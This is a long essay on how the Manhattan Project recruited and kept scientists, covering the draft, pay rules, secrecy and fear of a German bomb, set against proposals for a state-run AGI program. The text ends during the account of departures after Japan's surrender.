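# Manhattan Project recruitment compared with staffing a government AGI program

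## The comparison and the wartime conditions behind it

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of it in 1942 and ran it until the end of 1946, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Most of the work took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where factories separated the rare fissile form of uranium, and at Hanford, Washington, where reactors produced plutonium.

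The historian Alex Wellerstein used a once-secret postwar personnel report for *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. People left constantly, so the total who worked on the project was much larger. He estimates about 485,000 up to August 1945 and about 610,000 by the end of 1946. Only a small fraction were research scientists. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. It also received only 4% of the money, compared with around 80% for Oak Ridge and Hanford, according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar adds, in the Scientific American blog post *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the bomb*, that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by about the summer of 1942, and that the remaining work was mostly engineering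 and chemistry.

Since 2024, several people in and around the American government have called for or predicted a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A state AGI program is any government-directed effort to build AGI, whether its staff work for the government or for contractors. Many of the people best qualified to staff one already work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

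### The proposals and their plans for staff

The most detailed picture of who would work in a government AGI program and how they would live is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He presents it as a forecast more than a recommendation. He argues that private labs can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no government will let a startup's chief executive control a decisive weapon. He expects officials to step in once they grasp what AGI would mean for military power, and a core team of "a few hundred researchers" to move to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028.

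In the program he describes, researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure facility for handling classified information), and have "reduced freedom to leave". He doesn't think the military needs to become their employer, though he allows that it might. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the labs merging into a joint venture more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his).

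Aschenbrenner appeals to duty and the importance of the work to explain why researchers would accept. He concedes that the site won't have the comforts of today's AI researcher's "ridiculously-overcomped" life, but supposes that having the same small circle of colleagues will make up for some of that. He does not discuss what happens if a researcher refuses.

The official proposal offers even less on recruitment. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI first among its 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and all 12 members voted for the report. They defined AGI more strictly than usual, as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They made two specific requests of Congress. One was authority for the executive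 branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The other was a "DX" rating for items the program needs, which is the top priority in the system that lets defense orders be filled ahead of others. Both requests concern money and goods, and neither would directly bring in researchers.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. His account is closer to the truth than that of a South China Morning Post opinion piece, which describes a sovereign federal government that seized the land and "hired the scientists". The employment charts in the Army's personnel report count contractors' staff, and Los Alamos itself was a contractor-run laboratory. The government paid for it and directed it, but the University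 of California employed the staff.

Under Kuiken's version, most researchers would keep their employer and perhaps their pay, and the state would have to recruit far fewer people itself. The staffing difficulty would come later, because a lab that signs such a contract may have to introduce vetting, secrecy and travel limits, and its employees could then decide whether to stay.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used the comparison in public more than once. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said at Oak Ridge on February 28, 2025, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried out frontier models on their own research problems at the event, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman attended.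 The laboratories already employed these scientists and continued to employ them afterwards.

In Wright's account of how the wartime project got its people, the country asked and able people came forward. When the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission, its program of AI for science, it quoted Wright, who heads the department, as saying that the nation's "brightest minds and industries have answered the call" before and that the country was calling on them again. His account may fairly describe some physicists in 1943, but it leaves out what else they could have been doing.

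Writers who have thought more carefully about the design of a state AGI program also tend to pass over staffing. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), an early attempt to define a Manhattan-scale sprint to AGI, bases the comparison on massive funding and strategic urgency, and does not require the program to isolate its scientists at a remote site. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) mentions staffing in a parenthesis, where a passage about who could sit on an oversight board notes that many or even most lab employees "may have been drafted into the project itself". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) do treat staffing as an unsolved problem. Their list of about 400 research questions includes how a centralized American project could bring in other AI projects, at home and abroad, though they consider such a project unacceptably dangerous.

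### Objections to the analogy

In about 2019, before the present boom, Joseph Martin and Marta Halina argued against the comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Their claim that no AI project came near Manhattan-scale funding was true then but isn't now. Their points about people have dated less.

Martin and Halina first note that the Manhattan Project's experts were already in the United States when it went to war. Many of the physicists who had created the new nuclear science fled Central Europe in the 1930s, and a great number of them ended up in American universities alongside a young and energetic generation of local physicists. Nearly everyone with the relevant talents could therefore be "conscripted into the effort". AI researchers, by contrast, are scattered across profit-seeking companies with different aims, and Martin and Halina doubt that a modern state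 has either the clout or the "expectation of compliance" needed to gather them. They add that the wartime staff worked in fear of a Nazi bomb, and that worries about AI are less intense.

This is a good list of differences, but it presents refugees, conscription, secrecy and fear as parts of one unrepeatable situation, without showing which of them brought people to the laboratory. The absence of a draft today hardly matters if fear was the main reason people came, but if the draft was the main reason, patriotic feeling can't make up for its absence.

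Wellerstein writes that secrecy affected every part of the Manhattan Project, and that the vast majority of its workers never knew what they were making. The secrecy also partly failed, since Soviet spies still got deep into the project. He would accept a repeat only under a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. His argument is more about democratic accountability than hiring, but it also applies to hiring. A program that copies the wartime restrictions burdens everyone it wants to recruit, and the wartime record gives no assurance that the restrictions will keep it secure.

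The comparison has spread anyway. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear weapons analogy has prevailed over more than fifty others for AI, and that the Manhattan Project framing is among the parts of it that analysts have examined too little. She also notes that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of private companies decide whether to release a powerful AI model. This contrast matters for staffing because Groves never had to hire physicists away from a company that was building its own bomb.

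In *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), Adam Tooze argues that the difference is money. He writes that the makers of AI are not "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" and that private fortunes and financial engineering drive the work. He is describing the race as a whole, but money also shapes each researcher's choice. A lab researcher who left for government service could be giving up a financial stake in the AI boom, whereas a physicist who went to Los Alamos usually gave up a university post for a while.

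Some critics of the comparison still support a national program. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) reply to the commission that the Apollo moon program is the better model. They calculate that each program took about 0.4% of American economic output a year, or $100 billion at today's scale, but unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was civilian and public. Apollo also paid to train people. Martell's mother took a mathematics degree in 1962 on an Apollo-related scholarship. Training people is a sound answer to a talent shortage, but it is slow and would do little for a program that hoped to reach AGI within two or three years.

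### Five conditions and a test

Five features of the early 1940s could explain why scientists joined. The country was fighting a total war that drew in the whole economy and most careers. It had a draft, and a man of military age in civilian work needed a deferment, an official delay of his call-up because his job was essential. Few private employers wanted nuclear physicists. Academic pay was modest, so the project didn't need high salaries to match it. Finally, nearly everyone the project wanted to hire feared the same enemy.

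To see what each of these did, it helps to write down the choice that a recruit faces. A person joins when

pay + purpose + working conditions − restrictions > outside option

where every term stands for what the thing is worth to that person, and the outside option is the best alternative open to someone who turns the offer down. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly. The inequality is a way of keeping accounts, and its main use is to show that a government can fill a laboratory either by making its own offer better or by making the alternatives worse.

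| Wartime condition | Effect on the choice | Counterpart today |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | Raises purpose, lowers the outside option | Rivalry with China, short of war |
| The draft | Lowers the outside option | A volunteer military |
| Few private employers | Lowers the outside option | Several frontier labs bidding for the same people |
| Modest academic pay | Lowers the outside option | Very high pay at the labs |
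| A commonly feared enemy | Raises purpose | Disagreement over whether the main danger is China, the technology or the government's own use of it |

Four of the five worked at least partly by making the alternatives worse, which speeches about scientists answering a call leave out. The last row depends on threat perception, meaning what a person thinks the main danger is and how urgent they think it is. A researcher who fears AGI itself more than China may see the purpose of a crash program as a reason not to join.

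The physicist Robert Christy is a small example of the test. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on motives for joining, he recalls going to the project's Chicago branch because the work was more interesting than his outside option, teaching twelve hours a week at Illinois Tech. When Oppenheimer later asked him to come to Los Alamos, he was delighted, because like most of Oppenheimer's students he "would more or less follow him to the ends of the earth". He mentions neither wages nor Germany. The same collection includes a Hanford reactor operator for whom better-than-average wages were "the only incentive", and a young woman who went to Oak Ridge because her brother had died at Pearl Harbor. People may remember their own motives too kindly, but these accounts show how differently recruits could weigh the terms.

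People also keep deciding whether to stay after they have signed on. Wellerstein reports that turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month, and that resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one. Of those who resigned, 14% had found another job and 20% blamed working or living conditions, while only 2% complained about wages. This happened during a total war, so war alone doesn't keep workers from leaving when they have somewhere else to go. If the scientists stayed, something more specific than the war must have kept them there.

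Listing the differences between 1943 and the present therefore settles little. For each condition, we need to know whether it caused the wartime result or was merely present, whether it holds today, and, if not, whether anything could replace it. High pay might replace a draft, for instance, if a government could offer it. A limit on leaving might replace loyalty, but it would also make recruiting harder, since recruits who knew about it would count it among the job's restrictions when deciding whether to join.

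The inequality leaves out nationality and the legal employer because they determine whether anyone can make the offer at all. Refugees were central to the wartime effort, but a program today may be unable to employ a foreign person, which American export law broadly defines as someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The legal employer matters because agencies and companies work under different rules on pay and hiring.

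Aschenbrenner envisions a program with a few hundred researchers, far fewer than the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers in June 1944 and fewer even than Los Alamos had. Recruiting them could still be hard, because they would have the best outside options in the field, and a handful of refusals could hurt the program. He also expects automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work with few people directing them, to arrive during the program's life. If it does, the government would need willing researchers mainly at the start, and refusing to work would give them less bargaining power as the systems improved.

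## Los Alamos from 1943 to 1945: what a physicist could choose instead

Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling around the United States asking physicists to join a laboratory that the Army was still building. The online history *The Manhattan Project* calls the tour highly successful. When he reached Los Alamos in mid-March, recruits began to arrive from Princeton, Stanford, Minnesota and six other universities.

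A young American physicist whom Oppenheimer approached could instead have stayed in a university department that was losing people to war work, joined another war laboratory, taken an industrial job at government-controlled wages, or entered the armed forces. His outside option was the best of these alternatives, which for most of the people Oppenheimer wanted was another war laboratory.

### Rival laboratories with the same paymaster

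The government began putting civilian scientists to work on weapons in June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war. Much of this work went through the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), an agency that placed contracts with universities and companies. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) credits OSRD with technologies and medical treatments that helped win the war. The agency eventually engaged tens of thousands of scientists. In March 1944 The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reported about 1,100 research contracts in force. In principle, their terms left the contractor with neither a profit nor a loss.

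Physicists had already joined other war work when Los Alamos opened in 1943. Its best-known rival was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley had helped staff it by recruiting people who built cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, and a bomb laboratory would want the same people. One of them, Edwin McMillan, left Berkeley for the radar laboratory. Lawrence then moved him to San Diego to help run a Navy underwater sound laboratory. McMillan joined Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley in 1942 and moved to Los Alamos the next year. The government paid for his work on radar, sonar and the bomb, all within about three years.

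*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, reports that many people who wanted to come had other war commitments they could not break. This is an insider's account, since David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume, handled draft deferments at the laboratory. The core of the first staff came from groups already working under Oppenheimer. He needed other laboratories to release the rest.

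James Conant, the president of Harvard, could help Los Alamos recruit from rival laboratories. He had authority over them as chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, the part of OSRD that dealt with weapons, and he was also Groves's technical adviser. Losing a physicist to the bomb still hurt a radar group, but a small circle of officials could decide where he was needed more. A state AGI program would have nobody in Conant's position today, because the frontier labs answer to different owners.

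The project could also use some compulsion. The Manhattan District, the Army's name for Groves's organization, compiled a personnel history of every site except Los Alamos. When a firm refused to release someone, the War Manpower Commission, which controlled civilian labor, sometimes declared the person available over the firm's protest. The same controls discouraged people from leaving. An employer could refuse a certificate of availability to a worker it still needed, and without one the worker technically could not take another job for sixty days.

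Private companies competed little for nuclear physicists. Of the 29 people Hawkins and colleagues name in the first scientific staff, 28 came from universities, other war laboratories, hospitals and public or nonprofit research bodies. Only Edward Condon came from a company, Westinghouse, and he left Los Alamos in May 1943.

Industry hired physicists and paid better than universities. But in 1943 no company sold anything that used nuclear fission, so a nuclear physicist who went to industry would probably have changed fields and quite possibly ended up on another war contract. The private market mattered far more for craftsmen. The project needed 2,500 more electricians to finish Hanford and Oak Ridge on schedule. When ordinary recruiting failed to find them, Groves, the War Department and the electricians' union worked out a plan to borrow them from other employers for ninety days at a time.

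This difference helps explain the high turnover among Hanford's construction workers. According to the Manhattan District, Boeing in Seattle and the Kaiser shipyards in Portland were among the employers that competed for Hanford's workers and pushed up its pay. A physicist who was tired of Los Alamos had no comparable employer trying to hire him for nuclear physics.

### What the draft did

According to *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)* (Wellerstein 2012), conscription began in 1940 and eventually took 11 million men, with a peak of about 200,000 a month. The system's 6,270 local boards decided whom to draft. The law did not let them defer a whole occupation or everyone at one workplace, so an employer seeking deferrals had to show that each man would be hard to replace.

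Secrecy made it awkward to request draft deferments. Early in the bomb project, OSRD officials wrote to draft boards in cryptic terms, describing one man as a "cyclotron engineer" on one of the agency's most important projects. Some boards suspected the men of trying to escape their duty.

In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, asked OSRD about protecting even his junior assistants from the draft. He needed them badly because he had looked for women with physics degrees to do the work and found very few with the right training. He also argued that the assistants knew so much that the enemy could learn a great deal by capturing one of them at the front. But he insisted that he did not want the project to become a refuge for men dodging military service. The Army later acted on the same worry about capture by tracking soldiers who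 left the project for other units and barring them from the European theater and anywhere else they might be taken prisoner.

According to Wellerstein, the deferment problem seems to have gone away in October 1942, when Groves signed a letter that in effect authorized automatic deferments for his project. Army records suggest it came back. The Manhattan District describes a "hands-off" policy, lasting until late 1943, that left contractors to argue most cases with the draft boards. Meanwhile, the deferment rules kept tightening, and Groves stepped in for 31 young scientists and technicians whose employers could not explain their work to a board.

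| Date | Draft rule | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1943 | Boards spared married men who kept a home for children from before Pearl Harbor | Contractors hired such fathers where they could |
| October to December 1943 | Boards began to call up these fathers, and deferments for dependents ended on December 11 | Thousands of workers lost their protection |
| January 1944 | Men under 22 needed a special exception | 566 young scientists got one by mid-May |
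| May 1944 | Stricter standards applied to men under 26 | The Army backed only those in highly essential work |
| February 1945 | Men under 30 had to be irreplaceable | The project could certify up to 6,000 deferments |

In December 1943 the District gave up its hands-off policy and set up a board of three Army officers to review cases. From then until the end of 1946 it approved 61,219 applications, including renewals, so some men were counted more than once. Of the draft-eligible men whom contractors needed, the District knew of only one it failed to keep, whether as a civilian or in uniform.

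Technical men in uniform usually served in the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army created in May 1943 for those who were already soldiers or whom it could no longer defer. After a War Department ruling in February 1944, Los Alamos could not protect its small group of highly trained employees under 22 from the draft, so the Army inducted them and sent them back to the laboratory as soldiers. The laboratory also took in graduates of the Army's college training program. By the time of the first atomic bombing, the Manhattan District had individually picked more than 3,500 scientific and technical soldiers for the project as a whole. The Nuclear Museum gives a much lower peak for the detachment, about 1,800 in 1945, close to the 1,917 enlisted men at Los Alamos alone that November.

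These soldiers, some with doctorates, worked alongside the civilians on worse terms. Hawkins and colleagues report that the research groups' long, irregular hours clashed with barracks duties, and that promotion in rank was the soldiers' only material reward for good technical work. The Army had no housing at Los Alamos for married enlisted men, and security rules stopped them from bringing their wives even to Santa Fe. The Army could have discharged the soldiers and let the laboratory hire them as civilians, but it wanted to keep them under military control and feared hard feelings if men left the service in wartime to take jobs on a secret project.

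The scientific and technical staff at Los Alamos were on average under thirty, so the draft was a concern for most of them. A young physicist outside war research ran a real risk of being drafted. Hawkins and colleagues complain that the Army was rapidly taking such men and often giving them work poorly suited to their training. A physicist in war research was much safer, and probably about equally safe in any laboratory, since a radar laboratory could ask for deferments too. The draft therefore helps explain why young physicists did war work, but it hardly explains why any of them chose the bomb over radar.

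The draft does little to explain why married men with children were among Oppenheimer's first recruits. In early 1943 draft boards were not yet calling up most fathers, so a physicist with a family could weigh the offer without much fear of being drafted. The draft probably did more to keep younger and single men in their jobs than to bring them to Los Alamos. From December 1944 the boards could call up "job jumpers" who changed employers without permission, including men the Army had earlier rejected as unfit.

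### Salaries by rule

Los Alamos paid younger scientists on the OSRD scale, which was based on their degrees and the years since they had earned them. It paid other scientists on a principle of "no loss no gain", which kept them at their previous rate. University salaries normally covered ten months, so a professor now working all year received twelve-tenths of his old salary.

The second standard preserved peacetime pay differences within the laboratory. Companies had paid more than universities, so a physicist from industry could earn more than one from a university who did similar work. The laboratory had to pay technicians without degrees the market rate for their skills, and they often earned more than young scientists who ranked above them. It could pay by formula only when other employers weren't competing for the same people.

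An example shows how little the formula offered as a lure. Suppose a university paid an assistant professor $3,000 for a ten-month year, which is $300 a month. Under the twelve-tenths rule Los Alamos would pay him

$3,000 × 12/10 = $3,600 a year, or $300 a month for twelve months.

His yearly income and the time he works for it both rise by a fifth. The table compares this with his alternatives. The $3,000 and the industrial physicist's $400 a month are illustrative figures. The electrician's pay assumes a 48-hour week at the documented Hanford rate of $1.55 an hour, with no overtime premium. The last row is a private's basic pay from 1942.

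| Job | Monthly rate | Months paid | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post | $300 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Los Alamos, coming from that post | $300 | 12 | $3,600 |
| Industrial job, or Los Alamos coming from one | $400 | 12 | $4,800 |
| Electrician at Hanford | $322 | 12 | $3,869 |
| Army private | $50, plus food and lodging | 12 | $600 |

Another OSRD laboratory does not need its own row because Los Alamos used OSRD's pay scale for young scientists, so an offer from one would probably have paid about the same. Pay can hardly have affected a physicist's choice between radar and the bomb. A laboratory salary was far higher than a private's pay, but a man who lost his deferment could not choose between them.

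Industry was the only alternative for which money could have mattered. In the example, the professor who turns down Los Alamos for a company gains $1,200 a year, or a third. But federal wage controls limited how much more a company could offer. Government contractors on cost-plus-fixed-fee terms had to get a War Department agency to approve their pay schedules. At Los Alamos, salaries above $400 a month were practically frozen.

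According to the Army's personnel history, the Manhattan District believed that university scientists had probably received the largest raises of anyone on its payrolls. Some of the increase paid for work beyond the academic year, some replaced lost income such as lecture fees and book royalties, and some brought professors' pay closer to that of colleagues from industry. In many cases, though, scientists asked for more than the District thought justified, and it agreed because the project could not succeed without them. The history covers laboratories such as those at Chicago and Berkeley but leaves out Los Alamos, where some scientists probably considered money too.

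Scientists bargained over pay, and the government could afford to pay more. Any salary above $9,000 a year needed the approval of Groves and the Under Secretary of War, but scientists' salaries were a trivial part of the budget. In June 1945 the monthly-salaried staff at Los Alamos cost about $175,000 a month, or $2.1 million a year, while Wellerstein puts the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at about $2 billion. Doubling those salaries for a year would have added about a tenth of one percent to the project's cost.

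Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless call salary policy the laboratory's greatest single personnel difficulty, though the trouble they describe came after people had arrived. The laboratory had promised raises for merit and length of service but had no approved way to give them. Its personnel director, the physicist D. L. Hughes, submitted a plan in June 1943, but it was not approved until February 1944. The officer who had to approve pay decisions worked in Los Angeles and knew little of the laboratory's needs. C. D. Shane took over as personnel director in 1944 on condition that this officer would no longer have a general veto over salaries. People resented unequal pay for equal responsibility, but that does not mean they had come for the money.

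### Who could set terms

If the draft and the salary rules gave physicists little reason to prefer Los Alamos to another war laboratory, the work itself and the living conditions had to provide more of the attraction. The living conditions were poor. Until the fall of 1944, staff could not travel beyond a limited local area or meet outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Official censorship of mail began in December 1943. Many of the staff had asked for it because of a rumor that someone was already opening their letters in secret. Throughout the period, a housing shortage made it harder for the laboratory to recruit and keep people.

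In return, the scientists won the freedom to talk openly inside the laboratory. Many had already worked in other war laboratories and were convinced by that experience that research suffered when each person knew only what his own task required, as was usual military practice. They strongly opposed this practice at Los Alamos, and the Army accepted open discussion in exchange for stricter isolation from the outside world to protect the secret. Oppenheimer ran a weekly colloquium where any member of the scientific staff could learn how the whole project was going.

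They also disliked the idea of military rule. In February 1943 Groves and Conant wrote to Oppenheimer that the laboratory would start as a civilian organization and become a military one when the dangerous work of building bombs began, with a chance for its scientists to become officers. Robert Bacher, who came from the radar laboratory, joined but promised to resign the moment that happened. The laboratory stayed civilian, and Hawkins and colleagues explain that the difficulties the Army had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear, so Bacher's threat may not have settled the matter. Still, the Army had good reason not to test it, since Bacher sat on the governing board and could presumably return to his radar job.

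Others turned the offer down or did not stay. Isidor Rabi, also of the radar laboratory, declined to move to Los Alamos and served as a consultant. Condon and W. R. Dennes, the only two general administrators under Oppenheimer at the start, had both left by the end of July 1943. Hughes went back to his university after a year. Well-known scientists could do this because other institutions would hire them. Leaving was harder for a 24-year-old with a deferment, and impossible for a soldier in the Special Engineer Detachment.

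Los Alamos had the most trouble recruiting junior scientists and skilled technicians, partly because security rules prevented it from sending recruiters to universities. Hawkins and colleagues say that senior scientists were often anxious to join, and the laboratory needed only a few of them. It had planned for about a hundred scientists, but its population then doubled about every nine months. In late 1943 it turned to Samuel Arnold, a dean at Brown University, and to an official of the national register of scientists, who looked for young people on its behalf. Physicists were still scarce in the fall of 1944, when Conant sent more scientists, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

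At first, the worst shortage was of technical and administrative staff. War work had already absorbed many people in these occupations, and the isolation and restrictions put off many candidates. These drawbacks mattered less to scientists, whose interest in the work and sense of its importance largely made up for them. This was partly because recruiters could tell physicists something about the project, and physicists could see what it meant. Recruiters could tell machinists and clerks almost nothing, which meant asking them to take a job in an unknown place for an unknown purpose. In terms of the inequality, secrecy kept the laboratory from offering these workers a sense of purpose, so it had to rely on wages.

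This is good evidence that purpose mattered. Gross and Sampat note that contemporary accounts also describe scientists joining war research in a spirit of volunteering, because they believed the country had to defeat a common enemy. There is no need to doubt this. But the same belief could also lead a physicist to work on radar, sonar or explosives, and fear of a German bomb gave only some physicists a special reason to prefer Los Alamos. The government had also closed off, or was itself paying for, most of their alternatives.

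That changed when the war ended. Without the manpower controls, the Manhattan District found that its laboratories were poaching staff from one another, and this became a common complaint. The laboratories were bidding for the same few scientists, all with government money. The poaching can't be attributed to any single cause, because peace had also changed much else, including people's reasons for doing the work. Scientists also complained about pay and working conditions. In March 1946 a committee under F. W. Loomis of the University of Illinois recommended higher salaries and more liberal terms of employment, and in June the District adopted the committee's figures as a ceiling. By the end of the year officials were considering uniform pay policies across the atomic laboratories, partly to reduce the competition between them.

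## The German bomb as a motive, and what happened when it was gone

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the American project. It is the easiest of the five wartime conditions to test because it ended first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, three months before Japan. If fear of Germany had been keeping scientists at the laboratories, they should have begun to leave that spring.

### Why scientists expected a German bomb

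*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) begins with the physicist Leo Szilard. In September 1933 Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more, and he kept the idea secret for six years. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, decided that the American government had to know. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein, another refugee, signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write.

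According to Wellerstein, the letter argued that the government should look into military uses of uranium, and it led to a small committee that got little done for several years. Belfield therefore overstates it when he describes it as a call for a Manhattan Project. The work grew only after the Americans saw encouraging British calculations, and Roosevelt approved an atomic program on October 9, 1941. The letter is still good evidence that fear of a German bomb was strong. Einstein signed it a month before war began in Europe and a year before America had a draft, so neither can explain why he signed.

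The fear was also reasonable given what people knew. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Belfield quotes, points out that German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and that nobody had grounds to assume they would lose their lead. Even a temporary German monopoly on the bomb was a terrible prospect, above all for Jewish refugees from Europe, who knew the regime firsthand. Many of them also knew the physicists who had stayed in Germany and how good they were.

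Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had left his wife behind in Poland, worked on the bomb so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written at the project's Chicago laboratory, calls German work on the bomb the main motive for the "initiative" American scientists had taken. Franck and his colleagues add that they lived in "constant apprehension" of what the Germans might achieve until the last day of the European war.

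As the word "initiative" indicates, the passage explains why scientists pressed the government to start the project. Szilard, one of those scientists, was among the seven members of the committee that wrote the report. The passage is weaker evidence about staffing, because the thousands of people who came later may not have had the same motive. Robert Christy, for example, never mentioned Germany among his reasons for joining.

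### What Germany was doing

Germany had no comparable project. Wellerstein describes German research as exploratory and says Germany never committed the resources or manpower for a real production program. Belfield, who relies mainly on Ellsberg and on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the decision against a full program to June 1942 and gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of the raw materials and labor that other arms production needed, a point Belfield takes from Adam Tooze's earlier work. Finally, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

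Los Alamos opened in 1943, after Germany had dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. Recruiters could still attract people who wanted to beat the Germans, because those people believed the race was still on.

Belfield concludes that the scientists' mistake brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because the United States would probably not have made such an effort unless many scientists had argued for it and volunteered. The claim is more convincing about the arguing than the volunteering. Without Szilard and the British calculations, Roosevelt might well have approved nothing in 1941. But by 1943 the government controlled most of the other jobs a physicist could take, so it could probably have staffed a laboratory with people who cared less about Germany.

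One reader replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The reader argued that in 1939 a murderous regime might have got the bomb first, and that this possibility justified the project. Belfield largely agrees. He says the scientists were arguably right to join given what they knew, and that better intelligence in 1942 or 1943 would have been valuable. He is more troubled that the program continued after the facts about the German effort came out.

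Belfield wants to warn AI researchers, who he fears will one day join a crash program because they wrongly believe that a rival, most likely China, is running one. Another reader objected that he had built his lesson on two exaggerated threats, the German bomb and the supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s. Governments also underestimate threats. Belfield himself notes that the United States expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. He accepts that his cases can't show which mistake is more common and offers them only as a caution.

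### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat's doubts began before he had good information about Germany. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, that General Groves came to dinner in March 1944 at the house where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Soviet soldiers were then dying by the thousands every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the project was betraying an ally. He also concluded, from the size of the project and how long it was taking the Americans, that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first.

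Rotblat stayed for the time being. The biographical study *Joseph Rotblat* quotes an interview in which he explains that he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He asked to go home only when he learned, toward the end of 1944, that they had long since abandoned their project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Leaving was unpleasant even for Rotblat, who had a university to return to. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file that portrayed him as a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that much of it was invented, because the agents had attached dates to conversations that never took place. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried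 about his wife.

Ellsberg says, and Belfield repeats, that officials kept Rotblat quiet by threatening to deport him. Rotblat mentions no such threat in his own account, and it would probably not have frightened him, since he was already asking to leave the country. In both versions, the authorities did not want his colleagues to know why he was leaving.

In *Retrospective*, an obituary for *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. That may be true, but it is hard to confirm, because Rotblat gave a false explanation for leaving and anyone else who left for the same reason could have done so too.

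### Nearly everyone else stays

Germany surrendered on May 7, 1945. No wave of resignations followed, and Los Alamos kept growing. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973) puts the settlement's population, including families, at 5,675 at the end of 1944 and about 8,200 in 1945. J. R. Zacharias arrived from the radar laboratory in July 1945 to run a new engineering division.

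Rotblat spent years asking why the others had stayed. Most often, they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the time to debate the bomb's use would come after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these scientists part of a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

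This is the best direct testimony on the question, but it comes from a man with a strong view of the matter, who gave it forty years later. He had to reconstruct part of it from conversations after the war because he couldn't discuss the subject once he had announced that he was leaving.

His account also conflicts with what the Chicago scientists wrote at the time. Rotblat says it was evident by late 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but Franck and colleagues wrote in June 1945 that they had feared one until Germany surrendered. News of the German failure probably reached some scientists months before others, or some didn't trust it. Many of Rotblat's colleagues may not have known in late 1944, so they can't all have ignored the news, and that date is a poor one for testing how much the German threat motivated them. May 1945 is better, because everybody knew that Germany had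 surrendered.

### Departures after Japan's surrender

The first successful bomb test took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. American planes bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9, and Japan surrendered within days. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes a "mass exodus" that began before the summer was over.

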